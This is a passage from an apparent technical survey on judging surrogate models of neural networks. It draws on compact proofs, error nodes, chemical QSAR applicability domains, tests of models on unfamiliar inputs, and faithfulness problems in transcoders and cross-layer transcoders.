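| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

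The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the percentages fall only because the proofs establish less of that accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the value that would lower the model's accuracy most. A local replacement model instead fills in whatever the transcoder missed with the true value for that prompt.

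The tightness of a bound can therefore measure how good an explanation is. Some of the short proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. The 151 models varied in how closely they fit this description, and proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for the models that fit it better. For one family of proofs, a linear fit to this relationship explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

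Even with one layer, Gross and colleagues ran into accumulating errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and approximating the product by its main component leaves a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases.

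Other researchers have since applied the method to a few more small networks. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes addition on a clock face, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to do well and can come from any source. However, the method is useful only for claims that cover many inputs, so it would suit an attribution graph poorly. An attribution graph concerns one prompt, and the shortest proof of what a network does on one prompt is to run the network.

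The closest attempt on a language model uses crosscoders, relatives of the cross-layer transcoder that reconstruct the activity at many layers from one shared set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to turn any crosscoder into a proof automatically, without a new hand-written proof for each model and task. The proof uses the layer-by-layer recursion above. For a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters, the resulting bound is vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer.

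One of the error terms in that proof is also useful as a training penalty. It arises because several features usually drive the same neuron, and the neuron's nonlinear response to all of them together differs from the sum of its responses to each. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total input to a neuron. Adding the error term to the training loss raised this to 60% while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full crosscoder when it was trained with a stronger penalty, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Researchers can therefore train surrogates to be easier to bound, but this has not yet produced a useful bound for a whole language model.

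### What an error node records

An error node is most like a residual, since it measures how far the surrogate fails to satisfy the target's own equations at one place on one prompt. On that prompt, it is more informative than an engineer's residual because it has a direction as well as a size, and its edges in the attribution graph show how much it contributed to each later feature, with attention held fixed. It needs no stability constant there, because its effect on that prompt is fully known.

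On any other prompt, the local replacement model provides neither a bound on the error nor a model of how it changes. In the earlier numerical example, it reused the stored error of 0.3 after a word changed, although the real gap had grown to 0.7. A certified surrogate would have given a limit on the error for the new prompt, perhaps 0.9, before anyone ran the network on it. A discrepancy model might have predicted 0.4, give or take 0.3.

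For a single new prompt, the researcher can easily correct the error by running the network, finding the gap of 0.7 and building a new local replacement model. A claim about acronyms in general needs more, because no one can run the network on every acronym. A simple first step would be to record the error at the same layer and matching position on a few dozen acronyms spread across the claim's range, then publish the average and the spread alongside the graph. If the errors are all close to 0.3, it is reasonable to treat them as a constant for similar acronyms. If they range from −0.5 to 0.7, the graph for one acronym is a poor guide to the others at that point, even if its features look convincing. This would be a very crude discrepancy model, and like the line fitted to the machine's output, it could fail badly outside the range of the data.

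## Finding the range of cases in which a surrogate can be trusted

Errors measured on a few dozen acronyms indicate only what errors to expect on similar acronyms, so a researcher who relies on them has to say what counts as similar. Chemical regulators require this kind of statement for the surrogates used in their field. Testing a chemical on fish or rats takes time and money, so companies sometimes submit a prediction from a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity from its structure. The builder of a QSAR collects chemicals that laboratories have already tested, describes each by a few numbers called descriptors, such as its molecular weight, and fits a formula that predicts the test result from those numbers.

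In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the information that should accompany a QSAR when a regulator considers it. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that the model predicts, since two laboratory protocols can give different results for what sounds like the same effect;
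2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can check the model's performance;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. measures of how well the model fits its own data and how well it predicts new data;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The OECD made the mechanistic interpretation optional because chemists can't always supply one, and it did not want regulators to reject a useful model for lacking it. A replacement model must have a mechanistic interpretation, and its users need a domain of applicability as much as toxicologists do.

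### The applicability domain

The applicability domain is the range of chemical structures and responses over which a model's predictions have a stated reliability. OECD guidance (2007) illustrates this with alcohols, whose narcotic effect follows a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. A line fitted to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which have two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms, can be used to predict the effect of pentanol, which has five. Methanol, with one carbon atom, and octanol, with eight, belong to the same family but are outside the domain because one is lighter and the other heavier than every alcohol used to fit the line.

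Other chemical families justify this caution. Among the aldehydes, a similar relationship between toxicity and fat solubility holds only up to ten carbon atoms, because longer molecules act by a different mechanism. Acrolein, the smallest member of a related family, is much more toxic than the trend among the family's larger members suggests.

No sharp line separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. A narrower domain gives more reliable predictions but covers fewer chemicals. How narrow it should be depends on the decision the regulator has to make.

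### Measuring distance from the training data

The simplest domain includes every chemical whose descriptors all fall within the ranges found in the training set. This works badly when descriptors are correlated. Suppose a training set of 50 chemicals has two descriptors, weight and solubility in fat, with a correlation of 0.9, so heavier chemicals are nearly always more soluble. A new chemical might be 1.5 standard deviations heavier than average and 1.5 standard deviations less soluble. It is probably within the range of each descriptor, yet the training set contains nothing like it. The smallest convex shape that contains all the training chemicals would probably exclude it, but this shape becomes slow to compute with many descriptors.

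Toxicologists often use a distance called leverage, which takes correlation into account. Let $\mathbf{x}$ hold a 1 followed by the new chemical's descriptors, and let the matrix $X$ have one such row for each training chemical. The leverage is

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}\mathbf{x}.$$

With a single descriptor, this simplifies to

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

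where $n$ is the number of training chemicals and $\bar{x}$ is their average. If the test results scatter around a linear formula with variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted formula's value at $\mathbf{x}$ has variance $\sigma^2 h$. High leverage therefore means that the training data do little to fix the prediction there. By convention, a leverage above $3p/n$ is a warning, where $p$ is the number of descriptors plus one. Since the leverages of the training chemicals add up to $p$, the warning value is three times their average.

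In the example with 50 chemicals, the warning value is $3 \times 3/50 = 0.18$. The heavy but insoluble chemical has a leverage of 0.94. An equally heavy chemical with a solubility 1.5 standard deviations above average has a leverage of 0.07.

For the alcohols, we can use the number of carbon atoms as the descriptor, because each extra carbon adds the same weight. The five training alcohols average 4.4 carbon atoms, and the squared deviations from this average add up to 17.2. The leverage of octanol is $1/5 + 3.6^2/17.2 = 0.95$.

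| Alcohol | Carbon atoms | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pentanol | 5 | 0.22 |
| Methanol | 1 | 0.87 |
| Octanol | 8 | 0.95 |
| Nonanol | 9 | 1.43 |

The warning value here is $3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$, so the leverage rule rejects only nonanol and accepts methanol and octanol, which the simple range excludes. With so few training chemicals, the rule is too lenient to be of much use. It could never flag a training chemical, because none can have a leverage above 1.

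The rule makes more sense for a larger set. The OECD describes a model, fitted to 86 chemicals, that predicts how toxic a chemical is to the fathead minnow, a small fish. Its one descriptor compares how readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid and in water. The warning value for leverage is $6/86 \approx 0.07$. Six of the training chemicals exceed it, as do two of the eight other chemicals the model made predictions for. A training chemical with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its prediction error can look small even if the line is wrong there.

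Leverage also misses gaps in the middle of the data. If the alcohols in the training data had one to three or ten to twelve carbon atoms, an alcohol with six or seven would have almost the lowest leverage possible, despite being far from all of them. Methods that estimate how densely the training data fill each region can find such gaps, though they tend to exclude more chemicals.

None of these measures can detect a new mechanism that the descriptors don't reflect. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a simple carbon chain doesn't change how the chain affects fish, and simple esters act in the same way. But an ester with a halogen next to its carbonyl group reacts with large molecules in the body and is far more toxic. If a model were trained on halogenated chains and simple esters, its training data would include both parts of this new chemical, and the chemical's weight and solubility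 could be ordinary.

Knowledge of mechanisms can also widen a model's domain. Phenols and anilines are different classes of chemical, but they act on fish in the same way, so a single model can cover both. The same grouping would fail in a model that predicts genetic mutations, because aromatic amines such as the anilines often cause them and phenols do not. The right domain depends on the predicted effect as well as on the chemicals.

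### Judging one prediction at a time

Even a valid model with a carefully defined domain can give a bad prediction for a particular chemical. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore sets out how regulators should judge individual predictions. They check that the input describes the chemical correctly, that the chemical is within the domain, that the prediction is reliable and that it answers the regulatory question. For example, if a rule depends on whether solubility is above 0.10 milligrams per litre, a prediction of 0.09 with high uncertainty isn't enough to apply the rule, even if the model is good.

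Regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the model's domain. When the chemical is near the edge, or its position is unclear, they need other evidence of reliability, such as the model's record on similar chemicals, especially ones outside its training data. Good results on such chemicals can support a prediction even outside the original domain, because the domain may have ended there only for lack of data. The assessor rates the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high, and high uncertainty in an important element can make the whole prediction unacceptable.

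Agreement between models further supports a prediction if the models are independent, for instance if they use different training data or methods. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) added a reporting format for results that combine several predictions. An interpretability researcher could similarly build attribution graphs for one prompt from two separately trained transcoders and see which paths appear in both.

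The OECD is particularly careful about predictions that a chemical is harmless. Some QSARs search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm. If they find none, the molecule may be safe, or it may contain a dangerous fragment that was missing from the training data. A feature's absence from an attribution graph is ambiguous in the same way, because the transcoder may never have learned a feature for something the network uses.

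### From the conditions tested to the conditions of use

A QSAR's builders can compare a new chemical with dozens of tested ones, but the builders of a medical simulation may have only a few laboratory experiments, none of them in a patient. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan et al., 2017) proposes a way to decide whether such experiments are relevant to a model's context of use. The analyst describes the conditions of the experiment and of the intended use, lists the differences, and looks for evidence or expert knowledge about whether each one matters.

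Luraghi, Bridio and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability analysis to evaluate credibility of an In Silico Thrombectomy procedure*, applied the method to a simulation of a treatment for stroke. A surgeon passes a folded mesh tube, called a stent-retriever, through the arteries to a clot in the brain, lets it open so that it traps the clot, and pulls both out. The simulation predicts whether the clot will come out, and its intended use is in virtual trials that may involve hundreds of patients. The main experiment for checking it differed from those trials in several ways:

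| | Experiment | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | One silicone model with average dimensions | Each patient's own arteries, surrounded by brain tissue |
| Device | One size of one stent-retriever | Any of several commercial devices, in a size that suits the patient |
| Clot | An artificial red clot made from sheep's blood | Red or white clots of various lengths and in various places |
| Flow | A steady flow of warm salt water | The patient's blood, held back by a balloon while the clot comes out |

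The team ran this experiment three times, which shows that the result is repeatable but does not fill the gaps in the table. Other evidence helps with some of them. Luraghi and colleagues also tested how each of the three devices in their library folds and opens, and compressed real clots of both colours to measure their stiffness. Evidence about the vessel walls is harder to apply to arteries. The simulation treats all walls as rigid, and a good match with silicone would not show that this assumption is harmless in an artery, which deforms differently.

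The simulation also cannot represent a clot breaking into pieces, so more experiments with intact clots would not extend its range to clots that break.

A test may also measure something other than what the user wants to know. *In silico trials* treats this as part of applicability, since the quantity of interest may be something inside the body that no experiment can measure directly. Similarly, when a claim is about the steps a neural network takes to reach its output, checking that a replacement model predicts the same next token does not measure those steps, even if the test prompts closely resemble those in the claim.

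For the acronym experiment, the list of differences would include the length and wording of the name, the number of letters already given and the fixed attention patterns. A researcher might be able to dismiss some of these. For example, if the features for the first letters of words behave alike for "Digital" and "Numerical" in a few tests, the choice of word probably matters little. The fixed attention patterns are harder to dismiss, and repeating the experiment with attention still fixed would not help, just as more tests with whole clots would not.

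### What happens outside the range

Researchers can directly test how well a weather model extrapolates by leaving part of the record out of its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather much faster than a physical simulation. They trained one version on all the data for 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. They then tested the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

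The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, although it forecast global weather about as well as the other version. Strong cyclones are so rare that failing on them barely changes an average score. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A domain based on location alone would therefore have been too narrow for these versions, and one based on storm strength would have fitted better.

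FourCastNet gives a forecast without a margin of error. A surrogate that states its uncertainty might warn its users when it meets cases unlike those it was trained on. *A Probabilistic Optical-Layer Surrogate for Risk-Aware Control-Plane Decision Making* (Lamba Karanam, 2026) provides a test of this. Its surrogate predicts how far the quality of a signal in an optical-fibre network will exceed the required minimum, in decibels (dB). The prediction is a probability distribution, which gives an interval that should contain the true value 80% of the time. The share of cases in which the interval actually contains the true value is called the coverage.

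Lamba Karanam trained one surrogate on an American network with 14 nodes and another on a European network with 37, using a simple physical formula to generate the training data. Each was then tested on its own network with data from the same formula, and on the other network with data from a more detailed simulator:

| Training network | Test network | Average error | Width of interval | Coverage |
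|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 0.380 dB | 1.55 dB | 0.907 |
| American | European | 0.472 dB | 1.50 dB | 0.780 |
| European | European | 0.394 dB | 1.66 dB | 0.915 |
| European | American | 0.395 dB | 1.65 dB | 0.895 |

When the surrogate trained on the American network was tested on the European one, its coverage fell from about 0.91 to 0.78, while coverage hardly changed in the other direction. The same surrogate's coverage was already down to 0.834 when it was tested on the American network with the detailed simulator, so the change of simulator accounts for more than half the drop to 0.78.

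A coverage of 0.78 is closer to the intended 0.80 than 0.91 is. The surrogate started with intervals that were wider than necessary, which left room for larger errors. If its coverage had been exactly 0.80 in its original setting, the same growth in errors would have reduced it to about 0.68, assuming normally distributed errors. It is more worrying that the intervals narrowed slightly as the errors grew.

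A harsher test showed the same pattern. Lamba Karanam trained a simplified, three-input version of the surrogate and tested it on data from a different emulator, where about a quarter of the true values were outside the range seen in training. The average error rose from 2.74 to 11.31 dB, while the interval narrowed from 9.32 to 8.64 dB. Coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.25. Unlike a Gaussian process emulator, this surrogate is a neural network that learned its uncertainty from data, and nothing forced that uncertainty to grow on data unlike its training data.

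The simplified surrogate could still rank paths through the network to some extent. Given one path that works and one that doesn't, it ranked the working one first about 67% of the time, compared with 89% on familiar data and 50% for guessing. So a surrogate can be useful for ranking in more cases than for predicting amounts. The same may be true of attribution graphs. Even on a prompt where the sizes of the edge weights are badly off, the weights might still show which of two features matters more.

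A surrogate can also be inaccurate on inputs within its training range. Lamba Karanam trained another surrogate on simulated data chosen to resemble the operating conditions of a real network run by Alibaba. Its average error was 0.43 dB on simulated data but 3.44 dB on the real network. A difference between the simulation and the real equipment seems a likelier cause than the one Lamba Karanam gives, and no measure of distance between inputs would have revealed it. Lamba Karanam attributes the larger error to the narrow spread of the real values (a standard deviation of 0.45 dB), but a narrow spread should make values easier to predict. Always guessing their average would have given an error of roughly 0.36 dB.

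### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small models, simplified them with methods common in interpretability research, and checked whether the simplified versions still matched the originals on new kinds of input.

Their main task was to complete strings of brackets. In a correct string, every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can sit inside other pairs. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". Depth is the number of brackets still open, so "([{" has a depth of three. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The researchers scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets,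 so that a model had to look back at least that far to find the right type.

Each of several test sets contained 20,000 strings of brackets. One reused patterns of opening and closing from the training set but with different types of bracket. Others had patterns absent from training, in shorter and longer strings, and another had deeper nesting. The original transformers, which had two layers with one attention head each, were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the more deeply nested strings.

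The first layer appears to work out the depth at each position. The head in the second layer then looks for the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To do this, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They found the directions along which the keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training strings, and discarded the rest.
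- They sorted the keys and queries from those strings into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the vectors alone, but made the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which still got almost all of them right. The agreement on familiar patterns was therefore not enough to conclude that four dimensions explain how the head works. Clustering led to a similar gap between familiar and new patterns.

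The simplified model's mistakes suggest that it keeps mainly the strongest signals in the keys and queries. One of these is whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, while finer differences in depth are weaker. A model that keeps mainly this signal tends to attend to a bracket whose depth is wrong by two. After "([{", for example, it could confuse the bracket at depth three with the one at depth one and answer ")" instead of "}". With eight dimensions, the simplified model still did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

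In the appendix, the researchers also tested fresh strings from the same source as the training set. Almost all of these strings had new patterns, because so many patterns are possible, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The nearly 100% agreement came from an unusually easy test of familiar patterns at most 30 symbols long, much shorter than typical training strings. This makes the result more troubling, because the four-dimensional model failed on ordinary new cases as well as exotic ones.

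The third simplification, which made the head attend to a single position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Suppose the original head gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, which is round, and 20% to each of three square ones. The square brackets together can outweigh the round one and produce the wrong answer, whereas a head that attends only to its top choice gets it right. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would therefore expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does. In a safety assessment, overestimating the network this way is worse than underestimating it, because it hides a failure.

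Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, as well as on Java functions with deeper nesting. This time they reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and measured agreement with the original model only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower for the other languages than for Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

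The gap depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which the model can often guess from nearby text. It was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function, which the model has to find and copy. One head seems to do much of this copying. Reducing it to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. An average over all characters and heads would have hidden most of this difference.

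These gaps do not appear in every case. In another task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no clear gap when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the outputs were longer.

These experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a replacement model, because the transformers were small and the simplifications affected attention, which a replacement model leaves intact. But reducing dimensions and training a transcoder both keep what accounts for most of the variation in a sample of data, so both can lose a signal that is weak on average but decisive in particular cases. Friedman and colleagues point out that adding unfamiliar cases to the sample might not fix this, because the important signal could still be weak compared with others.

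### Drawing a range for a replacement model

The methods from chemistry and engineering suggest several ways to draw the range of a finding made on a replacement model:

| Basis for the range | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of prompt, such as its length, language and spelling | A person's judgement | Differences that nobody thought of |
| Distance from the transcoder's training data | Statistics on the residual streams seen in training | Gaps in the data, and wrong steps on familiar text |
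| Share of influence from error nodes | A run of the network and a new graph for each prompt | Features that reconstruct the output well but by different steps |
| Agreement on similar prompts, without the stored errors | Runs of both models on each prompt | Matching outputs from different steps |

Distance from the training data is practical to compute. If the residual stream has 4,000 dimensions, the matrix $X^{\top}X$ in the leverage formula has 16 million entries, which a computer can accumulate while the transcoder trains. Computing the leverage of any new stream then takes a fraction of a second. This could identify text that is very unlike the transcoder's training data. But the bracket experiments give reason to doubt that it would be enough, because the four-dimensional model failed on new strings from the same source as its training data, which no reasonable distance measure would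 have flagged.

The share of influence from error nodes is a more direct check, because it reflects what the transcoder missed on the new prompt. A high share, as on the scrambled request for malware, is a clear reason to distrust the surrogate on that prompt, but a low share is only weak evidence that it can be trusted.

Some of these measures have been tested more than others. Ameisen and colleagues measured next-token agreement, without the stored errors, on passages of general text, and used influence scores to compare transcoders. Friedman and colleagues measured agreement on deliberately unfamiliar inputs, but for simplified attention. Neither group sorted prompts by their distance from the training data, or by the share of error nodes, to test whether claims about the network failed more often as either measure rose.

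A fairly simple experiment could test whether the share of influence from error nodes helps to show where a surrogate can be trusted. A researcher could collect 100 acronym prompts, some ordinary and others with long names, foreign words or misspellings. For each prompt, they would build a graph, record the share, and reverse the features for one of the words in the original network to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. If the predictions succeed on 90% of the prompts with a share below 0.2 and on only half of those above 0.4, the share can help to identify the cases in which to trust the surrogate. If they succeed equally often in both groups, the share can't help with this.

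Without such a result, it is safest to trust the surrogate only in the range that direct tests have covered, and to describe that range in terms a reader can check. For example, a finding might hold for English names of three to five words, in normal spelling, with one letter of the acronym already given. A name written in capitals without spaces would be outside that range until someone had tested such names, even if its graph had hardly any error nodes.

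## Checking whether the surrogate works the way the target does

Suppose a researcher tests the acronym finding on dozens of names, and the replacement model gives the network's answer every time. The network might still reach those answers by other steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one. Insertion sort puts each item in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then combines them. A researcher can't distinguish the two from inputs and outputs alone, but can do so by looking at the computer's memory halfway through, or by changing an item at that point and watching what happens next.

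### What a surrogate takes over from its target

By this standard, a reduced-order model starts with an advantage over an emulator. Suppose a simulation of heat moving through a building uses a matrix $A$ whose entries depend on how easily heat passes through each wall. To find the effect of a thicker north wall, an engineer changes the entries for that wall and recalculates the reduced matrix $V^{\top}AV$. The reduced-order model then responds to the change through the same equations as the simulation. If the north wall never varied in the runs used to fit an emulator, nothing in the emulator corresponds to that wall, and the engineer has to run the simulation again with thicker walls.

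A surrogate that keeps the equations can still give the wrong response. The patterns in $V$ come from runs with the old wall, and the new wall may produce temperatures that no combination of those patterns can match. The engineer can detect this by putting the surrogate's answer into the full equations and calculating the residual.

A replacement model combines features of a reduced-order model and an emulator. It keeps the network's attention heads and residual stream, much as a reduced-order model keeps the target's equations. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which is like an emulator because researchers fit it to the MLP's inputs and outputs without using the MLP's weights. Any difference in mechanism between the replacement model and the network is most likely to be in the transcoders, so comparative process tracing would start there.

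Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the network's, because the transcoder has to predict the output of one MLP using one nonlinear step. The next transcoder then starts again from the network's true residual stream. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still use a somewhat different mechanism within a single step.

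### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoders easily found the correct solution, with one feature for each neuron.

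Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The layer being copied has no special treatment for $p$. The transcoder, however, learned an extra feature that adds

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This "datapoint feature" responds to $p$ and writes $p$, which is the right answer. The features for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

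The sparsity penalty causes this because the correct solution needs three active features to handle $p$, while the datapoint feature handles it alone. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

Suppose, for example, that $\lambda = 2$, $b = 5$, and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$ itself, $p\cdot x = 3$, so the feature writes 1 in each of the first three places. If the first entry drops to 0.9, the real layer returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$ in those places, but the transcoder returns $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$. An attribution graph for $p$ would trace the second output to all three inputs, although in the real layer that output depends only on the second input.

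Language models memorize some passages that appear often in their training text, and a datapoint feature may be faithful for these. But the graph looks the same whether the network memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. In the example, for the first three entries at $p$, the two Jacobians are

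$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{T}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The MLP and the transcoder have identical outputs at $p$ but very different Jacobians. Olah therefore tried adding the sum of the squared differences between the Jacobians' entries, $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}}\rVert_F^2$, to the transcoder's training loss. In this example, the sum is $3\times 1^2 + 6\times 2^2 = 27$.

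For a real MLP, with thousands of inputs and outputs, calculating the whole table for every training example would take too much computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. This only requires finding how the outputs change when the input moves along $v$. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, the average of $\lVert (J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}})v\rVert^2$ equals the full sum. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors give 75 and the other six give 11, so the average is 27.

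The Jacobian can tell us something about mechanism because it depends on the layer's weights. For a layer of ReLU neurons, it is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither the Jacobian nor what the layer does. Olah sees the Jacobian as a natural standard form for the layer's weights.

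In the toy model, the new penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three entries were still slightly off. The penalty may work less well in real networks. A transcoder can exploit it by learning features with large weights and very high thresholds, which change the Jacobian a lot but are barely active and so incur little sparsity penalty. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small entries for those other concepts, which a readable surrogate ought to leave out. Olah describes the note as preliminary, to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

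The penalty also compares one layer at a time, but a cross-layer transcoder can go wrong across several layers, because its features can write to the outputs of MLPs that have not run yet.

### Two steps collapsed into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

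$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is $1+1-1 = 1$. In every other case $e$ is 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g+h$ does the same for c XOR d. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which gives the final answer. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations:

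| Case | Number of inputs | $e+f+g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer was trained on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. In one version, only eight features were active, all in the first layer. Four of these each activated on one of the four inputs that make the statement true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs. The transcoder had replaced the two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. Ordinary transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned the second step correctly.

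Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs can't reveal the difference, but an intervention can. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. Setting $e$ to 0 before the second layer runs changes the network's result to $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1) = 0$. The cross-layer transcoder still gives 1, because its first-layer features have already written that value.

The training loss favors such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty applies only to features active on a given input, so a lookup table with many entries adds little to the loss if few of them are active at once. Writing to extra layers also adds little. Because the penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers counts as $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each have a total of 9. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the single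 feature's penalty is even smaller by comparison.

The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that the single feature would also count as 9. Someone who tried a similar change on Qwen-3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts.

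### Signs of the same problem in language models

A real language model has no known list of steps to compare with, so the evidence there is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. If computation had moved into early features, the cross-layer transcoder should have more active features in its early layers. It did, often with more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer.

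They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2, a model from Google with 2 billion parameters, on a few dozen prompts. With ordinary transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the top answer, while with a cross-layer transcoder, almost all the contribution came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

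The two surrogates suggested different explanations for one prediction. The MIT License, a short legal text that accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 predicts "sell" almost with certainty. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features that promote forms of "sell". The graph from the cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb-list features, and there the prediction looks like pure memorization of the licence.

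The researchers tested the verb-list features on new prompts. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing them in the network changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the network can use such a direction in general, but weaker evidence that the direction is a separate step in completing the real licence, because the network might also have memorized that text. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case and the ordinary transcoders wrong.

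### Disturbing the network and the surrogate

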